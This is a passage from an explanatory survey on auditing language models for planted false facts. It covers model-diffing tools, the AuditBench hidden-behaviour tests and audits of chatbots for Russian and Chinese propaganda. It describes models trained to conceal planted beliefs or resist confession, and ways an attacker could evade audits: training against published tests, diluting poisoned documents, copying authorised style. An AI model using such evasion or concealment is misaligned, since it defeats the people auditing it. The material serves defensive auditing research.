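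Yet when the user pushed back twice, the trained model gave up its claims more readily than ordinary SDF models did. A model can therefore show no internal sign of disbelief and still abandon a claim under mild pressure. An investigator who has the weights should test for internal signs of disbelief and also challenge the model's claims in conversation.

In a final stage, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose again and matched ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measurement, so the researchers warn that the higher score may not mean deeper belief. An attacker could likewise train the altered model against a published test the pharmacist relies on, such as asking for surprising beliefs or reading the model's reasoning, until the model passes.

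## Experiments that compare a model with its earlier version

A pharmacist who has the hospital's model from before finetuning can compare the two versions to find what changed, which researchers call model diffing. She then doesn't need to recognise a planted dose by how it looks inside a single model. The simplest method is to ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers, but she has to choose the questions. Newer methods aim to show what a model learned in finetuning when nobody knows what to ask.

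### Turning a difference into words

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* presents a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs the same text through both versions and subtracts one set of activations from the other. For the token at position $j$, the difference is

$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{finetuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}$$

where both hidden states come from the middle layer. The texts are a random sample, chosen without regard to the finetuning. The researchers took 10,000 samples of ordinary pre-training text, kept the first five tokens of each, and averaged $\delta$ separately at each of the five positions. Differences peculiar to one text mostly cancel out. The average, $\bar\delta_j$, shows how finetuning shifted the model's activations whatever the text was about.

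The average is a long list of numbers, and the researchers used three techniques to interpret it:

- **Logit Lens** treats $\bar\delta_j$ as if it were the model's last hidden state and computes which tokens it favours.
- **Patchscope** gives the finetuned model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man 1135 → 1135 hello → hello ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model tends to continue with a word for whatever the inserted activation represents. The researchers used three such prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high with all of them, which removes words that come from the prompt itself.
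- **Steering** adds a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the activations at every token while the finetuned model answers an ordinary request. The researchers searched for the largest multiple that still gave coherent text.

One of their models was Gemma 3 1B, finetuned on synthetic documents with false advice about baking cakes. Patchscope produced "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

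### The topic and the false claim

The researchers tested the lens on 33 altered models, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had false facts implanted by SDF, one for each combination of four original models and five sets of false claims. Of the rest, six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats.

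GPT-5 acted as the investigator. It received the tokens and the steered texts, could send a few prompts to both the original and the finetuned model, and then described what the finetuning was for. Other investigators could only chat with the two models. A second language model, which was given the right answer, graded each description from 1 to 5.

| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
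|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper claims from these results that the lens makes an investigator more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The second ratio divides by 1%, so a small change in that figure would change the ratio a lot. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% may be a share of individual runs rather than of models. The table does show that chat alone almost never revealed the details.

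For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 means the investigator identified the topic, such as cake baking. Higher grades require specific claims from the documents, such as baking at 450°F. With the lens and five prompts, the investigator missed the broad aim of only three of the 33 models, so it found the topic of at least 17 of the 20 false-fact models. It reached a 4 on ten of the 33, so at most ten false-fact models scored that high, and probably fewer, since the investigator also did well on some of the other models. Its description of the cake model, which mentioned technical culinary instruction and "thermal techniques", scored 3.

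The lens therefore recovers the topic of the false documents far more reliably than the claims in them. Still, an investigator who knows the topic can ask both models about it and see where their answers differ. Five prompts raised the share of models graded 4 or higher only from 24% to 30%, but an investigator with more time could use many more.

How much the topic helps depends on what the investigator already knows. If the pharmacist downloaded a model from a stranger who claimed to have finetuned it on poetry, and the lens returned "dose" and "tablet", she would have good reason to worry. She could then check a thousand drug doses instead of searching a hundred million facts. But if the hospital finetuned the model on dosing guidance, she would learn nothing new from those words.

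### What produces the traces

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every finetuning document is about the same subject, so the model can predict the documents a little better by leaning towards that subject all the time. To test this, they removed the lean by replacing the part of each activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

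$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{finetuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^T}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

Here $P$ picks out the part along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps everything else. After the replacement, all three models tested got worse at predicting their own finetuning documents. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at this, but no more than when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

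The researchers themselves object that narrow finetuning leaves unusually strong traces, and that more varied training leaves weaker ones.

An attacker can weaken these traces by adding unrelated text to the false documents. The researchers mixed web pages into the training data of three small models. One page for every ten false documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of pages and documents, no investigator averaged above a 2. The usual SDF recipe already uses equal numbers, so an attacker who follows it would make the lens largely ineffective, even unintentionally. The extra pages can also weaken the planted claims, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B.

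If the overfitting explanation is right, the lens would probably also miss the false dose of Arvol. If the hospital's file contains guidance on 200 drugs, its documents have dosing in common. One wrong number is not a shared subject, so a bias towards it in every text would not help the model fit the documents. The average difference would therefore be much the same whether the file gave 5 mg or 50 mg. The researchers did not test a case like this, since each of their false-fact models learned from documents that were all about the false claims.

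The lens does not require the version from immediately before the finetuning. In most of the tests, the earlier version was a chat model. The researchers repeated the comparison for ten false-fact models using the base model instead, so the difference also included everything learned in chat training. The investigator's grades did not change significantly. If the hospital lost its own copy of the earlier version, the pharmacist could use the public model it was built from, if that is still available.

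### Comparing the scores of possible next words

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the outputs of the two versions instead of their activations. Before a model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives every token a score, called a logit. For a token $v$ after some text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{finetuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

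A positive $\Delta^v$ means that finetuning raised the score of $v$. The method works as follows:

1. Run both models on about 1,000 random web texts and record the scores at each of the first 30 positions, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and rank the tokens by that count.

Finetuning may raise "cake" from the 50,000th most likely next word to the 5,000th after a question about the weather, even though the model might never write "cake" in reply. Comparing the next-word scores from before and after finetuning reveals this change, which would not show up in conversation. The comparison requires complete scores from both versions, which an ordinary chat window does not provide, and both must divide text into the same tokens. It does not require activations.

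For a model trained on the false cake advice, the most frequently boosted tokens included "Technique", "Professional", "Precision" and "Frozen". Most of these reflect the subject or tone of the documents. "Frozen" is also a clue to a specific claim, because the documents recommended frozen butter.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the same false advice, diluted with up to two web pages for every false document. At every level of dilution, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens, and an investigating agent given its tokens got better grades. This makes dilution a less reliable defence for an attacker. But the test used one small model and one set of false claims. It also used the Logit Lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in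 Activation Differences* reports stronger results with Patchscope.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of the beliefs was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. From one pass over ordinary web text, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of them. "AI" was among the most boosted tokens in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 15% and "chocolate" in 12.5%.

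These tokens name the subject of a false belief but not the claim itself. Kocher and colleagues could match "chocolate" to the right belief because they had the list of 52. An auditor without the list would have to guess what the model had learned about chocolate and ignore boosted words such as "for", "with" and "XYZ".

The choice of texts affects which changes the comparison finds. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a false belief about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought out "odds" and "probability", which matched a false belief about how to write probabilities. Kocher and colleagues suggest that an auditor who suspects a topic can choose texts about it. The pharmacist could run both versions of the model on the hospital's drug leaflets and look at the scores just before each dose. A sharp rise for "50" after "The daily dose of Arvol is" would point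 directly to the false claim. This is similar to asking both versions about every drug, but it would also show a dose that had become more likely without yet becoming the model's answer.

A model may also have learned about several subjects. Kocher and colleagues put the score differences into a large table $M$, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

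$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each group appears in each context. One test used a model trained on false claims about both cakes and comments in Python code. One group was almost entirely about baking and another was mostly about code. A third consisted of fragments of words in capitals, because the synthetic documents had headings in capitals. The method can therefore pick up style as well as content, and an attacker could copy the style of the authorised documents to make the attack harder to separate from authorised training.

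### Describing a difference in sentences

A list of tokens cannot express a relation such as "the daily dose of Arvol is 50 mg". A natural language autoencoder might, because it describes activations in free text. It has two parts that train together. A verbaliser turns an activation $z$ into a description $v$, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction:

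$$r = -2\,\big(1 - \cos(z, \hat z)\big)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the rebuilt activation. The reward is 0 when $\hat z$ points in the same direction as $z$, and −4 when it points in the opposite direction. Training gives the verbaliser no descriptions of what activations mean. The verbaliser has to write something informative because its text is the reconstructor's only input.

These autoencoders train on the activations of one model at a time. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing autoencoders can also describe the difference between two models' activations, a kind of input that was not in their training data. The experiments used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

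They first checked whether the descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. For example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give a description that mentions "queen". Across 30,176 such combinations, a single description named the expected word 80–87% of the time when they used the activations at the words themselves. It almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbaliser might have produced "queen" from "woman" alone, so they also tested only the cases where the word in the role of "woman" never led to the expected word by itself, and the rate was still 77–82%.

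They then took models finetuned to conceal a secret word, twenty for each of the four original models, and subtracted the original model's activations from those of each finetuned model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the finetuned models, and training the autoencoder further on activation differences improved the results on models not used in that training. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the finetuned model didn't have to write anything. This fits the finding behind the Activation Difference Lens that narrow finetuning shifts a model's activations regardless of the input text.

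On models trained to give bad advice, the descriptions were more useful than chat alone but less useful than the best existing diffing methods. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not use models with planted facts, so it is unknown whether an autoencoder would produce the sentence about Arvol. One false dose is probably much harder to find than a secret word that a model has to protect in every conversation. Even if the autoencoder did produce the sentence, the pharmacist would still have to check it by asking the model, because a description that rebuilds an activation well can contain mistakes.

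### Blind tests of auditing tools

Researchers who planted a fact can easily recognise it in a tool's list of words, so a fairer test gives the tool to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training to stop it from disclosing its behaviour.

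The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten predictions, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
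| Raw text completion, with many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with help from the same kind of model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for replies, with help from the same kind of model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues a piece of text outside the chat format. Audits with this tool succeeded 83–87% of the time on models trained on synthetic documents, presumably because such models continue an opening with something like their training documents. This is encouraging for finding implanted facts, and the tool requires no earlier version of the model. But each of these models was trained on documents about a single behaviour, so their training was narrow too. The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and had the stronger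 training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2% across all the tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for their finding that a tool can bring out the right evidence without improving the audit. When the auditing agent was given text completion without a helper model, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs, and it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. When the model had been steered towards honesty, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and a tool that labels activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

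None of the 13 configurations in AuditBench compares a model with its earlier version, so these results don't rank diffing against the other tools, but they do suggest how to read the diffing results. The grades for the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining come partly from agents that had to reach a conclusion, which makes them better evidence than a count of relevant tokens. The finding about 52 false beliefs relies on tokens that the researchers themselves matched, and an uninformed auditor would probably identify fewer than a third.

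### Changed and unauthorised

Even a perfect list of the facts that finetuning changed would include both Besten's correct new dose and Arvol's false one, but it would not show whether either change was an attack.

Harmless training leaves similar traces. Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, with the version before that training. The most boosted tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". For another model, which its developers had openly trained to love mathematics, the list contained many words for mathematics in several languages. An auditor who treated a clear trace as a sign of tampering would wrongly accuse the developers of both models.

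A difference in the weights is enough to show an unauthorised change in one situation, when a supplier claims to deliver an unmodified copy of a public model. The pharmacist can compare the supplier's file with the public one, and any difference disproves the claim. After a ROME edit, the difference would be in a single weight matrix. Even if she found a difference, she would not know whether the supplier meant any harm.

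In every other situation, the comparison depends on the earlier version being sound, because a falsehood planted during pre-training is in both versions and so doesn't appear in the difference between them. Using an even older version doesn't help, because the oldest finished version is the one that pre-training produced. A developer who saved copies during pre-training could compare them, but the difference between any two would include everything the model learned from the billions of tokens in between.

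### Subtracting the authorised changes

A natural reply is that the auditor should keep a record of the authorised training data and subtract the changes it explains. Whatever is left over would be unauthorised. The most exact way to do this is to train a third model, starting from the same earlier version and using only the recorded data. Let $h_0$, $h_{\text{auth}}$ and $h_{\text{suspect}}$ be the activations of the earlier version, this third model and the suspect model on the same text. Subtracting the expected change from the observed one gives

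$$(h_{\text{suspect}} - h_0) - (h_{\text{auth}} - h_0) = h_{\text{suspect}} - h_{\text{auth}}$$

The earlier version cancels out, so the auditor is comparing the suspect model with one that had only authorised training. This is the authorised-training standard, which best separated the hospital's four drugs, so the reply is right in principle.

Like that standard, it also requires someone to repeat the training at least twice to learn how much untampered runs differ by chance. Behaviour planted in pre-training remains hidden, because the third model inherits it from the same earlier version.

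It takes less work to read the record and cross off every change that it seems to explain, but one risk is crossing off too much. If Diff Mining returned "Arvol" and "mg", and the approved file had a page about Arvol, the auditor might consider the matter settled even though the page listed 5 mg and the model had learned 50 mg. This could easily happen because diffing methods recover topics much more often than claims. The auditor therefore has to compare the file with the model's current answers.

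An auditor may also dismiss too few changes as expected results of training, because training can change a model in ways its data does not suggest. The cat-loving model in the tests of the Activation Difference Lens was trained only on sequences of numbers, written by another model with the same preference. An auditor who read those sequences would find no mention of cats. The preference would therefore look like the result of an unauthorised change even if the developer had approved the sequences in good faith, and reading them would not reveal an attack if an attacker had supplied them. The lens revealed the preference before the investigator asked the model any questions, but it could not show who was responsible.

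The pharmacist does not need activations to check the doses in the approved file. She can ask the finetuned model about all 200 drugs and compare its answers with the file, which will show that it gives 50 mg for Arvol instead of the approved 5 mg. Diffing is more useful for finding changes outside the file. If the most boosted tokens included the name of a painkiller that the guidance never mentions, she would know to ask about that drug next.

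## Audits of deployed chatbots for planted claims

Outside auditors can test ChatGPT or Gemini only through the chat window. They usually ask chatbots about false claims that a propagandist has published and count how many answers repeat them. One Russian operation prompted much of this work.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites, unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz, the German broadcaster NDR found that the network's German edition published over 800,000 articles in three years and that 80% of its sources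 were channels on the messaging service Telegram.

Few people seem to read these sites. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found them so awkward to use that it suspected they existed mainly for automated collection. It named the tactic "LLM grooming", mass-producing false stories online so that language models repeat them. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's researchers wrote of a "potential intent" to do this. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, calls that intent almost certain in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

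Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Leaked documents about another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, describe a similar plan. Both are good evidence that people are trying to influence chatbots, but they don't show that a particular answer resulted from those efforts.

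### What the auditors asked and found

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard reported on a test of ten chatbots using 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists the chatbots, which range from ChatGPT-4o and Claude to smaller services such as Inflection's Pi. According to the broadcaster DW, NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways. A neutral version asked whether the claim was true, a leading version assumed that it was, and a malign version imitated someone who wanted text repeating it. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

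NDR got a much lower figure in 2026 by instead counting how often chatbots named the Pravda network as a source. They did so for only two of NDR's 30 queries, Centrum.cz reports. With so few queries, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 22%. NDR's journalists also warn that the network uses Wikipedia for manipulation. If a chatbot took a claim from a manipulated Wikipedia article, its answer would probably cite Wikipedia, and a count of Pravda citations would miss it.

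The British think tank Demos tested material from a different operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Euronews (2026) reports that Demos took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles. One, according to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, was that Ukraine uses the remains of dead soldiers in meat products. Demos put questions in English, German and French to models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

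Miller (2026) summarises the study, which he led, in *AI Manipulation*. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's purpose, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The 16.6% includes answers that endorsed the foundation's claims or treated its articles as a legitimate part of public debate. The tested models included small ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, so the rate may not apply to the developers' strongest models.

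CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet, tested chatbots on seven narratives that targeted Armenia before its June 2026 election, as Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan describe in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*. The journalists put neutral, leading and malign prompts in three languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. They ran every prompt twice, which gave 504 answers. Two language models scored the answers, and the journalists reviewed the scores.

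When CivilNet asked chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, 11 of 24 answers were a confident yes. That question covered one of seven narratives, and across the other six, only one of 144 answers to neutrally worded questions was wrong.

Even the 11 wrong answers may not have come from the propaganda. The campaign used faked videos of two rock musicians, Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, but the answers that Hovhannisyan and colleagues quote name other people, including the singer Serj Tankian and the actress Sati Spivakova. The journalists found no such criticism from them. A model that had learned the planted story would presumably name Mustaine or Filth, whereas one that was guessing would be more likely to name artists it associates with Armenia.

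### Lower rates and the data-void explanation

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) found much less repetition of planted claims than NewsGuard did. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, collecting 416 answers.

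Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three covered widely debunked claims, and the other five asked about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources. One of the debunked claims was that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and one of the last five questions asked whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Twenty-one answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

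All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, and none to the three about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a chatbot searching for them finds little except propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a similar finding by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich. In his working paper, AI tools were wrong more often when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

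The data-void explanation accounts for the citations better than for the false answers. Of the 21 false answers, 17 didn't cite a Pravda site, and about 14 came from Gemini, which never cited one. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the chatbots just made up the false claims, although they think several chatbots are unlikely to have invented the same one.

A data void, where few other sources cover a topic, doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist's articles should have most effect where nobody else has written anything, so data voids and manipulation both predict that chatbots will cite such articles mainly on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. But indiscriminate copying will still fill some data voids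 unintentionally.

### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Wording of the questions | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Neutral, leading and malign | Repeated the false claim | 33% |
| NDR, reported by Centrum.cz | Not specified | Named the Pravda network as a source | 2 of 30 queries |
| Demos, reported by Miller | Based on the foundation's narratives | Served the operation's purpose | 16.6% |
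| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | Neutral only | Direct propaganda | 7.2% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| NPR | Neutral and leading | Failed to debunk the claim fully | About 25% |

Audit results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In CivilNet's audit, direct propaganda appeared in 7.2% of answers to neutral prompts, 4.2% to leading prompts and 53.3% to malign prompts. The average across all three is about 22%, but without the malign prompts it falls to 5.7%, close to the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, so those prompts could account for much of the 33% it reported.

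Malign prompts test instruction-following as well as factual recall. A chatbot that repeats a claim when told to write a column as a pro-Russian analyst might reject that claim if asked about it directly. The result is relevant to preventing misuse but is poor evidence of a planted fact.

An audit's results also depend on which claims it tests. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions, poorly explaining how the questions were written, and neglecting sources of uncertainty in the answers. Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers to only 13 questions, so their results give limited information about other claims.

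NPR and NewsGuard's July 2026 test shows how scoring affects an audit's results. They put 30 questions about 15 recent narratives to six popular chatbots, without malign prompts. About three-quarters of the answers debunked the narrative. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the text, and reach the right conclusion. NPR counted all other answers, including mixed ones, as failures.

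NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Auditors who scored answers only as right or wrong would have had to decide whether the false attribution or the later caveat mattered more.

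Counting citations gives different figures. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda aligned with US adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. But an answer can cite a propaganda site to reject its claims. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites did not support the false claim, although ten of the 30 presented the matter as one of conflicting reports.

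Web search makes the results even harder to compare. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search. All six chatbots in NPR's test had web access, and the narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for most of the models to have learned them in training. Search results also change, and Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the failed answers, so repeating the test could give a different result even without any retraining.

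### An estimate of half a million answers a month

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine every month. Nobody counted these answers. The estimate multiplies several quantities for each country $c$ and adds up the results:

$$E = \sum_c N_c \times n_c \times u_c \times r \times 0.18$$

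$N_c$ is the population, and $n_c$ is the share of people who use chatbots for news, from a Reuters survey. $u_c$ is Ukraine's share of news interest, estimated from Google searches, and $r$ is the average number of prompts per chatbot visit. The last factor, 18%, is the rate of Russian-influenced answers in a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

The American Sunlight Project considers its total conservative, partly because it assumes that each person who uses chatbots for news does so only once a month. Other steps could make the total too high. The 18% comes from questions researchers wrote, which may differ from what users ask. It also seems to measure how often chatbots cite Russian sources, since the project describes it as Russia's share of the sources cited. Google searches may also be a poor guide to what people ask chatbots.

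Dividing the total by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. Alyukov and colleagues found that 5% of answers supported a false claim, and that 1% both supported a false claim and cited a Pravda site. At those rates, 140,000 answers a month would support a false claim, and 28,000 of those would also cite a Pravda site. Even these figures may be too high, because they chose questions about known falsehoods.

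### Separating search from training

Miller attributes Demos's results to search. Developers can reduce this problem by blocking sites, but that would not remove a claim that a model had learned in training.

DFRLab looked for evidence that models had been trained on Pravda pages. It found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier, in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. Their presence doesn't show that any model learned from them, because each monthly release of the archive has about two billion items and developers filter them.

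DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model without chat training, the first sentence of a known article to see whether it would complete the text. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, so that text must have come from training. The test could not assess the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

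The results for other operations were mixed. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce articles from the Russian site Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many sites in a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge loaded their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl does not run, so the archived pages were empty. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is fair for some articles. This does not establish that the Pravda network has changed what models answer, because a model that can complete an article may not endorse its claims when a user asks about them.

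To separate search from training, an auditor could put the same neutral questions to a model with and without web search, and to an older model whose training data ended before the claim appeared:

| Web search | Training data ended | Possible sources of a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| On | After the claim appeared | Search, training or guessing |
| Off | After the claim appeared | Training or guessing |
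| Off | Before the claim appeared | Guessing |

If turning search off makes the false answers disappear, the search results are the likely cause. The older model shows how often a model accepts the claim without having seen it. Since newer models may also guess more or less often than older ones, the auditor should add control claims that are equally plausible but that nobody has ever published. Let $F$ be the share of false answers with search off. The effect of training on the published claims is then roughly

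$$\big(F_{\text{new}}^{\text{published}} - F_{\text{new}}^{\text{control}}\big) - \big(F_{\text{old}}^{\text{published}} - F_{\text{old}}^{\text{control}}\big)$$

Suppose the newer model accepts 8% of the published claims and 4% of the controls, while the older one accepts 5% of each. The estimated effect is then 4 percentage points. In CivilNet's case, the control could be a question about whether renowned artists had criticised another prime minister whom no such campaign had targeted. If the chatbots answered yes about as often, guessing would better explain the 11 wrong answers.

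This test requires a way to turn search off completely, which not every chatbot offers. It also can't show whether anyone meant to influence the model. That requires evidence about the people who published the claim, such as the leaked documents. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* similarly argues that Demos's report shows chatbots repeating false stories but not that Russia deliberately rigged websites for them. Miller's evidence of rigging is that 98% of the pages Demos checked allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. That would be stronger evidence if Demos had shown that ordinary news sites rarely do the same.

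### State media that nobody aimed at a model

Propaganda written only for human readers can also influence a model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a large public training dataset with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the dataset.

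They then continued pre-training Llama 2 13B on three sets of Chinese documents: articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled articles on similar topics from similar dates, and ordinary web pages. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it described China as a democratic country.

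Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this effect. GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Annotators who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases, compared with about half for questions unrelated to China. Differences between languages can have other causes, and Waight and colleagues do not treat any single study as decisive.

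They believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. If so, OpenAI did not intend the slanted answers, but nobody attacked its models either. A government that learned of the effect could keep publishing the same articles to influence models, and an auditor would see no difference in the answers.

### Models whose developers may want the slant

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes Chinese regulations from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must screen for prohibited content and retrain their models to prevent it.

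Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and BaiChuan 60%, while the models from outside China refused at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China. BaiChuan's rate, 8.3%, was within that range, so its censorship appeared mainly as refusals.

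Training data alone probably doesn't explain the refusals. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models shrank for less sensitive questions, and it was much larger than the gap between each model's answers in Chinese and English. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation was the cause.

If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the refusal is intended. One Chinese model instead described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The developer may have wanted the model to withhold the truth but not to give that particular false answer. The model might also have invented the answer because censors had removed accurate accounts from its training data.

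Retraining such a model changes whose intention counts. If another company downloads a Chinese model and trains it to answer questions about Liu correctly, the new answers would be true and intended by that company, but they would go against what the original developer wanted.

Yandex, a Russian technology company, makes an assistant called Alice. Centrum.cz reports that the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi tested Alice and five other chatbots on seven questions about Russian disinformation narratives. Alice supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English, which would be six of the seven in each case. These percentages are very rough because there were so few questions.

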